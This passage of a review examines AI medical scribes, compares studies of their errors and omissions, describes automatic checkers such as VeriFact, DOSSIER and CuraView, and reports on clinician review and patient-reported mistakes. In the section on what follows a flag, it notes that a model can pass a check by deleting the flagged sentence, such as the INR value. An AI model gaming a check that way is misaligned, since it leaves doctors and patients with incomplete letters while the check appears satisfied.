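| Fox and colleagues, lenient | 115 | One AI model | 8.9, including duplicates | 97% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 | Two doctors with the transcript | 0.4 unsupported, 3.8 omissions | Not reported |
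| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Junior doctors who had read the script aloud | 2.9 | 70% |
| Taylor | 356 | The doctor who saw the patient | 0.4 | 32% |

The doctors at Davis reported about a twentieth as many omissions per note as the doctors who compared Asgari and colleagues' notes with a transcript line by line. The Davis scribe may have been better, but the second group's access to a transcript probably explains much of the gap. Results can be much closer when studies use the same counting unit. The August audit, which used models as checkers, found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that doctors reported at Davis.

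### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

Reviewers also disagree about what a note may add to a conversation. Suppose a patient describes burning stomach pain after months of daily ibuprofen, and the doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. If the note lists "peptic ulcer disease" but the doctor never used those words, some reviewers might count that as an error and others might not.

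In the April 2026 preprint *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues argue that a claim in a generated note is usually not an error just because nobody stated it explicitly. They had a language model review notes of 100 consultations under two sets of rules. When it flagged every claim that nobody had stated explicitly, the average error rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable clinical inferences, with help from SNOMED CT and other reference sources, the rate was 9.1%. Human reviewers found a rate of 10.4%.

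Some of the literal reviewer's objections were wrong. It flagged "postprandial pain" because the patient had said "after I eat", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Training a scribe to satisfy this reviewer would produce notes that avoid medical language.

The more permissive rules also allowed the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, a suggestion, never made by the doctor, to consider a specialist referral, and the phrase "in no acute distress". The justification for that phrase was that the patient had normal vital signs, but the printed conversation doesn't include any. A scribe that fills in standard phrases like this can also record an examination when the visit was a telephone call.

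The paper's sample note gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year), but in the conversation he mentions neither his age nor the number of cigarettes he smoked. These details look like routine summarising, so a reviewer who is ready to accept inferences could easily approve them.

The agreement with human reviewers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two reviewers can each flag about 10% of claims without flagging the same ones. The researchers changed the instructions and added the reference sources at the same time, so the effect of each is unknown. They work for Augnito, a clinical documentation company, which benefits from rules that give lower error rates. Still, human reviewers would not easily settle the question, since they often disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians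 judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An AI scribe can make an inference that sounds reasonable but is false. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health, described a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian.

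A better rule would allow rewording but require the note to make clear who drew any conclusion. In the example letter, "Her INR rose because of amiodarone" is probably true, but nobody wrote it in her record, and illness or another drug could have contributed. "Her INR rose from 2.4 to 3.4 after she started amiodarone, which can raise it" is as helpful to the GP without asserting a cause. The distinction also matters legally in Britain, where a scribe that adds its own diagnoses is probably a medical device.

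### Comparison with notes that people write

The August audit included no human-written notes, so its 31.3% doesn't show whether AI scribes are worse than doctors. Ashok Reddy and colleagues made that comparison for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

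The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, for whom the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' notes averaged 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). The scribes did worst on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were wider for visits with background noise or face masks, and that the researchers' contracts prevented them from reporting results for individual products.

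These are quality scores, so they don't show how many errors the notes had. Raters using this type of scale can also disagree widely. Fox and colleagues cite an older study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two raters' scores was 0.07. Six raters scored each note in the Veterans study, which should reduce the problem. That study also compared clinicians' finished notes with unedited drafts, so it doesn't show what would reach a patient's record after careful review.

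In everyday practice the gap may be smaller, or even reversed. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient trial. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The clinicians did slightly better on accuracy, but the scribe's notes were more thorough. This sample is small, so the evidence is weak. A plausible reason for the different result from the Veterans study is that its clinicians were writing for a study, while a doctor with a full clinic has less time to be thorough.

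Doctors also write things that their sources don't support. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from an AI scribe made by the company Suki with notes that experts wrote for the same 97 recorded visits. Reviewers reported invented content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the experts'. All the researchers had ties to Suki, so this result is more believable than one favouring the scribe would have been. But the reviewers may have been too strict, since they found inventions in a fifth of the experts' notes.

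Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than people do, relying on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But different reviewers counted the errors in the two studies, and the August audit shows how much a change of reviewers can alter a result. Asgari and colleagues' own experiment with clinicians is a fairer test because it used the same process to judge both kinds of note. The clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported content than the model's and fewer omissions.

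## Automatic checks on a draft

Software can look for errors in a draft before a doctor opens it. Some checks are fixed rules and need no language model. Others compare each statement with the patient record or with medical knowledge, or look for facts that the draft leaves out. The example draft has two errors, the old INR of 2.4 and the advice that one extra test is enough because amiodarone's effect "settles within a few days".

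### Fixed rules

Rule checks on a draft use the same kinds of codes and conditions as the alerts doctors see when prescribing, but they apply to written text, so the program has to extract the drugs, doses and results from the sentences or use coded entries stored beside them.

| Rule | Error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every test result has a date | "Her INR is stable at 2.4" | "INR 2.4 on 2 November", when there is a later result |
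| Units suit the drug | "Amiodarone 200 micrograms" | A wrong number with the right unit |
| Doses fall within a range | "Warfarin 50 mg daily" | "Amiodarone 200 mg three times daily", a real starting dose |
| Drug names appear in RxNorm | "Amiodarome" | Nifedipine in place of ibuprofen |
| No drug conflicts with an allergy | Amoxicillin for this patient | Amoxicillin, if nobody recorded the allergy |
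| A letter with warfarin and new amiodarone requests an INR test | A letter with no request | "Please test once next week" |

The example draft breaks only the rule about dates. It passes the interaction rule because it requests a test, although the schedule is wrong. A stricter rule could require a date for the first test and the words "weekly until stable". If another rule has already inserted a pharmacist's paragraph into the letter, the check only has to confirm that the paragraph is unchanged.

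Rule checks are quick and give the same answer every time, but a check with a missing drug code would fail without warning, as the amiodarone alert in Boston did.

Rules can also compare prose with the patient record, though less reliably. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, split summaries and records into single statements and compared them using rules for numbers, negation and the order of events, plus a measure of text similarity. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, the checker had a precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) of 0.89 and a recall (the share of actual positives that it found) of 0.82. Staff can trace each verdict to a rule, but the rules have to handle every way of phrasing a fact.

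### Turning a statement into a database query

Much of a patient record consists of tables of drugs, test results and vital signs. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks statements such as "She takes a blood thinner" by querying those tables.

The system finds the medical concepts in the statement and maps each one to its UMLS identifier, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" get the same one. A language model then writes a database query from the statement, the identifiers and the tables' column headings. It receives no patient data, so the hospital doesn't have to send the record to an outside company. The database runs the query, and the system chooses "true", "false" or "not enough information" based on the number of rows returned.

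A patient's record may list "warfarin" rather than "blood thinner", so DOSSIER adds a graph of 7.3 million medical relations drawn from research abstracts. Its queries can then follow links such as "warfarin is a blood thinner".

The wording of the query matters. This invented one tests whether her INR is 2.4:

```
SELECT * FROM lab_results
WHERE test = 'INR' AND value = 2.4;
```

It returns the result from 2 November, so the statement counts as true. But the GP will take 2.4 as her current INR, which needs a different query:

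```
SELECT * FROM lab_results
WHERE test = 'INR' AND value = 2.4
  AND taken_on = (SELECT MAX(taken_on)
                  FROM lab_results WHERE test = 'INR');
```

Once the laboratory has released the value of 3.4, this query returns nothing. DOSSIER treats an empty result as "not enough information", which at least prompts a clinician to look. Before the release, the check would accept 2.4 even with the better query, so it has to run again when the doctor opens the letter.

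Zhang and colleagues tested DOSSIER on 4,250 claims about 100 intensive care admissions, which they generated from 20 templates. On the hardest claims, which needed two tables and outside medical knowledge, DOSSIER scored 75.1%, compared with 55.0% without the concept tagging and the graph. The lower score is poor, because "not enough information" was the right answer for half of all the test claims. However, on claims that needed two tables but no outside knowledge, the full system scored 74.7% and the version without the tagging and graph scored 82.6%. It may be better to use the graph only for statements that need it.

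The researchers examined 50 of the errors and traced 34% of them to the tagging step. In one case the claim was about a product containing penicillin, and the taggers returned "allergy to penicillin". Rewording the claims also lowered accuracy, from 79.4% to 73.8%, which matters because generated letters don't follow templates. The language model was Claude 2, from 2023, and a current one would probably write better queries. But DOSSIER reads only tables, so it could not check "She reported no bleeding on 16 November" if that fact were only in a nurse's note.

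### Finding evidence in the notes

*VeriFact*, from Stanford, checks free text. It splits the draft and every note in the patient's record into statements. For each statement in the draft, it retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the notes. An *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the sources and the draft and reports problems, then labels the draft statement and gives a reason.

The labels are "supported", "not supported" and "not addressed". In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the dataset behind the tests, "not supported" includes statements that the notes contradict or only partly support, while "not addressed" means that the notes don't mention the matter. In one draft, the program wrote that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that staff had inserted it for a procedure, and the judge labelled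 the statement "not supported".

VeriFact, which uses AI to check clinical records written by language models, was tested on 13,070 statements from accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement. In its best configuration, VeriFact agreed with the majority label 93.2% of the time, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

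This doesn't show that VeriFact checks facts better than a clinician. The 88.5% is how often individual clinicians agreed with one another, while VeriFact's score is how often it agreed with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The two figures may also be for different units of text. In the January 2025 preprint, VeriFact scored 92.7% on whole sentences but 88.8% on single facts, and the clinicians' 88.5% was for single facts.

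Most statements in the model-written accounts were also supported, so a checker could score well while missing many errors. Clinicians often disagreed about the doubtful statements. When at least one clinician labelled an individual fact in a model-written account "not supported", their agreement was only 34%.

VeriFact did worse on accounts doctors had written, with agreement of about 79% even when "not supported" and "not addressed" counted as one label. Those doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes. If the example patient's cardiologist adds her reason for choosing amiodarone to the letter, the checker may flag that sentence even though it is one of the most useful.

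The old INR would be a difficult case for VeriFact. It performed about as well when its judge received facts sorted by relevance as when they were sorted by time, which suggests that the judge made little use of dates. It might therefore accept 2.4 because an old note contains that number. The test records also consisted of notes and reports, so a result stored only in a laboratory table would have been missing.

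Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps when only part of it is correct, as in "She continues warfarin 5 mg daily, and her INR is stable at 2.4", where the first half matches the record and the second doesn't. But splitting can introduce errors, as when VeriFact turned a list of tests and findings into the statement that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that scan can't show. The same language model wrote the drafts, split them and judged them, so a misunderstanding at one step could recur at another.

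### CuraView's evidence grades

*CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate knowledge graph for each patient. A language model reads the record and creates nodes for diagnoses, drugs, test results and other items, with links such as "prescribed" and "result of". For one patient, the standard instructions produced 240 nodes in seven disconnected pieces. Instructions revised to merge duplicates and group related blood tests produced 58 nodes in one connected graph.

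For each sentence in a draft, the system retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a language model grades the evidence.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Explicit support | The prescription matches the drug and dose |
| E2 | Indirect support | "She has diabetes", when the record shows only long-term metformin |
| E3 | No support | An operation that appears nowhere in the record |
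| E4 | Contradiction | Aspirin 325 mg, when the record has 81 mg |

In a test on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, CuraView found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. But a language model had created the errors by rewriting correct sentences, and they were probably far more common than errors in a real draft.

The estimate of how many of CuraView's flags would be right in practice depends on the share of test sentences that contained a contradiction. If 10% did, its test results would mean that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other sentences. In real drafts with errors in 1.47% of sentences, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, only about 30% of its flags would then be right. If the share was 40%, the default for the program that planted the errors, about 7% of its flags would be right.

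None of the nine node types in CuraView's graph is for allergies. The graph can record that a drug is contraindicated, so it might still include the patient's penicillin allergy in that form. If it didn't, CuraView would have nothing to contradict the sentence "She has no known drug allergies."

### Checking against medical knowledge

Here is what a good check against the record should return for the example draft.

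| Statement | Verdict | Safe for the GP to rely on? |
|---|---|---|
| She goes home on amiodarone 200 mg daily | Supported | Yes |
| She continues warfarin 5 mg daily | Supported | No, she will probably need less |
| Her INR is stable at 2.4 | Contradicted, if the check finds the 3.4 | No |
| Amiodarone can raise the INR | Not addressed | Yes |
| The effect settles within a few days | Not addressed | No |

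The program gives the true and false statements about amiodarone the same verdict because her record covers neither. To tell them apart, it has to check general medical statements against a medical source. It can confirm in a drug database that amiodarone raises the INR, and find in the hospital's anticoagulation guideline that testing should continue weekly until the INR is stable.

A checker needs a source that is independent of whatever misled the generator. If the generator retrieved an outdated guideline and the checker runs the same search, it will find the same guideline and approve the error. Looking up the current guideline by the codes of the drugs involved avoids this. DOSSIER used a graph built from research abstracts and kept only relations with at least 15 references, which is a sensible way to remove noise but could also exclude a recent change in advice.

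An LLM judge can also check a draft without a source, relying on its training. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried this on 300 clinical texts, of which 156 contained one wrong statement that physicians had marked. With the threshold set so that the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts, it caught 51.3% of the texts with errors. With a prompt that set no such limit, it caught 87.8% but flagged 52.8% of the correct texts. The warfarin–amiodarone interaction is well known, so a judge might do better on it than on a rare one, but a hospital shouldn't depend on that when it has a guideline to check against.

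The sentence "She continues warfarin 5 mg daily" could pass both kinds of check, because the dose is dangerous only in combination with the new amiodarone, and catching that requires a drug interaction rule.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Checking each sentence of a draft does not reveal what the draft omits. An earlier approach, used in *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), split a human-written note into single claims and measured how many of them the generated note contained. This is useful for comparing systems in the laboratory, but a hospital has no human-written version of a new letter to compare it with.

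Human notes are also an unreliable standard for checking drafts. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

They therefore built a benchmark from the transcripts themselves and released it in August 2026. A language model listed the facts in each consultation, other models audited the list, and the team corrected the clinician's note to match it. They then made a flawed copy of the corrected note by changing one thing. In 298 of the 500 pairs, the flawed note is missing a fact, and in the other 202 something was added or altered. Removing a fact was surprisingly hard because notes state the same fact more than once. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts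 failed their checks.

The researchers tested eight designs of LLM judge, varying whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the answer was yes/no or a score, and whether the judge answered once or eight times. They measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the matching note without the flaw, counting ties as half.

| Type of error | Flawed note rated lower |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 79% to 94% |
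| Omission | 50% to 63% |

Guessing which of two paired notes has an omission would be right 50% of the time. Real drafts are harder to check because they come without a complete version for comparison. On single notes, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes/no designs flagged at least 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the complete notes.

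Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and using software to optimise the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector of omissions in these tests. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the judge having nothing to look up when asked "Is anything missing?", whereas a false statement contains specific words it can compare with the transcript.

An automatic judge that scores whole documents can seem more reliable than it is. The review *Artificial Authority* describes one whose ratings of patient summaries agreed closely with clinicians' (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement) and took 22 seconds instead of about ten minutes. But a long summary could deserve a good overall score and still omit the request for an INR test.

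### Listing the facts first

A specific question such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is much easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues built a pipeline around such specific questions. One model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. An audit removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A model then looks for each fact in the note, and the program flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

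The pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission (72 of 293) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes (3 of 112). Each flag names the missing fact. The other successful method was a single prompt, written by optimisation software, that tells the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. When the judge had enough room to reason, this method caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. However, its flag is only a score below 10, so somebody still has to find the problem.

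When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from having a separate verdict for each fact. Averaging those verdicts hides an omission, because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes the average. Complete notes averaged 95.3% for coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

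A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. He was an author of the study, which comes from the same Composo team as the August audit. But *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also found that a group of models could match experts when checking whether facts were present in clinical summaries.

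Both methods did badly when the main statement of a fact was missing but the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four.

The example letter poses another difficulty. If nobody wrote an INR plan in the ward notes, no list of facts from those notes will include one. The interaction rule has to add the items:

- The letter requests an INR test by 24 November.
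- It asks for weekly tests until the INR is stable.
- It names who will arrange them.

The draft passes at most the first of these. The two techniques complement each other because the rule supplies the medical knowledge and the language model handles variations in wording.

### What to expect from 1,000 notes

The August audit of three commercial scribes found an omission in 87 of 565 notes, or 154 per 1,000. Applying the benchmark's rates to 1,000 such notes gives these results.

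| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it finds | 38 | 57 |
| Notes with an omission that it misses | 116 | 97 |
| False alarms among the other 846 notes | 23 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 52% |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 12% | 11% |

Most flags would be worth reading, but the absence of a flag would mean very little, since 12% of unflagged notes still have an omission, compared with 15.4% of all notes.

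These numbers are only illustrative because the thresholds did not transfer to real notes. On 261 notes from the audit, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 80 of 1,000 notes and raise about 190 false alarms. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of the others. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the audit's strict standard excluded.

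When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold using these notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. They did not reset the pipeline's threshold. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes, after clinicians label a sample of them.

### What happens after a flag

The system can block the letter, rewrite it or highlight the problem for the doctor. Blocking suits fixed rules that rarely raise false alarms, such as the hazard log's requirement for an INR test date before sign-off. It would work badly for the pipeline's flags on real notes, because more than a fifth of the apparently clean notes would be blocked.

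The draft is rewritten before the doctor sees it. The VeriFact paper suggests using the system's scores to decide whether to accept or revise a text. But a model can pass a check by deleting whatever was flagged. If it deletes the false statement "Her INR is stable at 2.4", the GP gets a letter with no INR. The program should insert the latest dated result instead, then run every check again.

Highlighting leaves the decision to the doctor, so each flag should state the specific problem. If a flag reads "The letter advises one INR test; the hospital guideline advises weekly tests until stable", she can correct the letter in a few seconds. A flag that reads "Score: 9 out of 10" would send her back through the whole record. Clinicians already dismiss most drug interaction warnings, and they would probably dismiss highlights too if most were wrong.

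### Errors already in the record

Suppose the patient's anticoagulation clinic had cut her warfarin to 4 mg a day the week before she was admitted, but the ward's admission note still listed 5 mg. Staff would copy 5 mg into the drug chart and then the discharge prescription, and the draft would match all three records. DOSSIER would find the prescription, VeriFact would retrieve several supporting notes, and CuraView would probably give the dose its highest grade. A dose-range rule would also accept 5 mg.

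VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. Even if a doctor corrects the dose in a later note, the old notes remain and the search can still retrieve them. More copies of the mistake make it look better supported. To find the error, somebody has to compare the letter with a source outside the hospital's record, such as the clinic's dosing history or the patient, who knows which tablets she takes.

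## Review by clinicians and patients

When the hospital's records are wrong about the example patient's warfarin dose, the patient can still catch the error, and so can the doctor who signs the letter if she remembers a call from the anticoagulation clinic. NHS England's guidance relies on the doctor, since it makes whoever uses a scribe responsible for checking its text.

### What sign-off asks of a doctor

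The five-sentence extract from the doctor's draft letter makes about a dozen claims. To check them all, she would have to open the prescription chart, the laboratory results, the allergy list and the hospital's anticoagulation guideline. She would also have to think of anything the letter leaves out. She will probably compare most of the text with her memory of the patient instead. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, 20 drafts would take an hour and a half.

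Some errors are easy to see, but others look like ordinary medicine. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes how a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). After a patient described their cancer history, the scribe wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which a doctor skimming the note could easily accept.

Review can work well on errors that read as nonsense, such as "plant care". According to *For the record*, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reduction would probably be smaller for drafts by language models, because a misheard word often produces nonsense, while a language model's mistakes tend to appear in sentences that make sense.

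*From authoring to editing*, a paper about trainee doctors and scribes, points out that sign-off protects patients only if the reviewer is good at reviewing and actually does it. Studies of scribes in everyday use mostly measure time and workload, which don't show whether either condition is met. A few small experiments have tested whether doctors catch errors.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

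In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictional patients. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors that the researchers had chosen:

- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
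- a reply that missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each error in four AI-drafted messages. Only five noticed the problem with the child's message, and only one corrected all four drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

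Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. Hospitals should therefore be careful about treating high editing rates, such as those among the Taiwanese nurses, as proof that drafts were checked.

The doctors were working on fictional messages and may take more care with real patients. But Biro and colleagues suggest that attention falls as a tool becomes more reliable. Four of the 18 drafts had a planted error, and if serious errors are rarer than that in a real clinic, doctors may miss an even larger share of them.

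Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in this experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, while the LLM judges did much worse on omissions. This casts some doubt on the idea that omissions are the hardest errors to notice, but with only four errors, the evidence is weak either way.

Doctors did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented event, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also had six omissions, but in 58% of cases the doctors had left out the same item when writing the note by hand, so the missing facts were probably minor. A single invented event is too little evidence to estimate how often doctors would catch a wrong dose.

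### Automation bias

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested more directly how far people follow a computer's suggestion. Radiologists read breast X-rays shown with a suggested score that appeared to come from AI. Very experienced readers gave the right score 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among less experienced readers.

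These percentages would not carry over to letters. A radiologist makes one difficult judgement about an image, and the suggestion answers that question. A doctor reading a discharge letter faces many claims, most of which she could check by looking them up. If she suspected the INR of 2.4, she could find the right value in seconds, but she sees nothing in the letter to make her suspect it, whereas the radiologist knows which judgement to make. The experiment does suggest that experience gives only partial protection.

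Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the evidence that relying on AI can harm doctors' performance as a "signal", meaning it comes from single studies or weak designs. He also reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors trained in AI. That counts against training as the main safeguard for scribes, although the doctors in the trial were making diagnoses, and checking doses and dates may be easier to teach.

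### What clinicians change in scribe drafts

Errors that doctors miss are hard to study in real clinics because nobody marks them, but the changes doctors make are easier to collect. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine. The clinicians used two commercial AI scribes. Software marked every inserted, deleted or replaced word, and eight researchers grouped these changes into 713 edits, each of which could concern more than one subject.

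| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medicines | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Swapping everyday and medical terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

One draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. Other edits changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, or "due to" to "likely due to". Most edits concerned the note's claims, and far fewer concerned its wording. Clinicians also moved text to other sections, cut repetition and added details their specialty needs.

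The sample included only edited notes, so it can't be used to estimate how often clinicians sign drafts unchanged. The researchers also didn't check whether the drafts or the corrections were right. A clinician who fixed the dose of one medicine may have missed a wrong dose of another.

In January and February 2026, the same group interviewed 30 clinicians who used one AI scribe about why they make these changes (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned adding detail for their specialty, 25 mentioned billing or legal requirements, and 26 wanted the note to look professional or be quicker to read.

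The errors they described often came from other people in the room. One scribe recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Another picked up a conversation about chemotherapy when a nurse came in with a question about someone else. Scribes also recorded possibilities as facts. One clinician said the draft listed a diagnosis as confirmed unless they explained aloud that a test was meant to confirm it.

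Some clinicians now talk differently so that the scribe can follow, for example by saying aloud that a rash is on the right arm when the patient only points. This improves the note, but the researchers worry that using more medical terms during the visit could confuse patients.

The interviews show that clinicians edit a scribe's notes for reasons other than error, so the number of edits is a poor measure of the scribe's safety. A clinician who changes "not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" may be protecting herself legally, and a surgeon may add weeks of physiotherapy to the note because an insurer wants to see them. The interviewees were frequent users and enthusiasts at one institution, so clinicians who gave up on the scribe may have had other complaints.

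Editing can also use up the time that drafts are meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI's reply than writing their own.

### Do highlights and source links help?

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe software that shows doctors where to look by highlighting sentences in a summary that may be unsupported and sentences in the source that may be missing from the summary. To find omissions, a language model scores each source sentence for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out. The software highlights a sentence if both scores pass their thresholds. The developers set the thresholds on labelled documents so that, on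 average, the software misses no more than a chosen share of the real omissions (15% in the main tests).

Three clinicians then reviewed 25 documents each. The software showed its highlights for a random 37 of the 75 reviews. In every review the clinician read the source and the summary, marked important facts that were missing, and edited the summary. The main measure was:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap (Y \cup S)|}{|T|}$$

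Here *T* is the set of real omissions, *Y* the sentences the clinician marked and *S* the sentences the software highlighted. An omission in *S* counts even if the clinician ignored it.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician or the software marked | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
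| Fall in the omission rate after editing | About 12 points | About 12 points |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79.0% is therefore partly due to the definition. The clinicians' own detection improved by about ten points, which could be chance, and their finished summaries were no more complete than those they edited without help. Clinicians changed 51% of the unsupported sentences the software had highlighted and 58% of those it had not, so the highlights don't explain the difference in the third row.

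The test was small, the clinicians were co-authors, and a language model scored the finished summaries for omissions, but the clinicians varied widely in how many omissions they found. Without highlights, two of them found 70% and 63% of the omissions, and the third found 20%. With highlights, the third still marked only 33%. If a hospital gives all its letters to one reviewer, the share of omissions caught could depend heavily on who that reviewer is.

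Highlights also stop being useful when there are too many of them. Each review showed about 25 possible omissions, of which roughly 18% were real by the study's standard. On a set of hospital discharge summaries with long records, the software had to highlight 66% of the source sentences, about 236 per patient, to meet its 15% target, so a doctor who read them all would not save much effort.

Linking each statement to its source does not ensure that reviewers check it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 researchers who used it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited them about as much. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated screen kept them from using the links properly. They were not clinicians, but doctors face similar time pressure.

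In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with charts of the patient's data beside the text. They found the information they needed more easily, but the reviews took as long as before because they were responsible for the whole report and checked all of it. That may still be a good result even though the hospital saves nothing, since patients benefit if a display helps doctors check everything in the same time.

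Reducing the amount of text that needs checking may work better. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, used a fixed template for letters explaining genetic test results to cancer patients. The model could fill in only certain sections, so oncologists had to review only those. Seven oncologists still found an error that could harm the patient in 15 of the 50 documents, although they typically rated the effort of correcting a document as low.

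For the example letter, a template could keep the pharmacist's paragraph on amiodarone and warfarin fixed and highlight only the date of the INR and the name of whoever will arrange the next test. The doctor could then check both details in less than a minute before signing.

### Mistakes that patients notice

Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, studied AI scribes because patients had told local Healthwatch groups that the tools were putting errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). Stanciuc describes four of the cases that Healthwatch England made public in August 2026.

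One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind diseases such as multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A fourth recorded a doctor advising the patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

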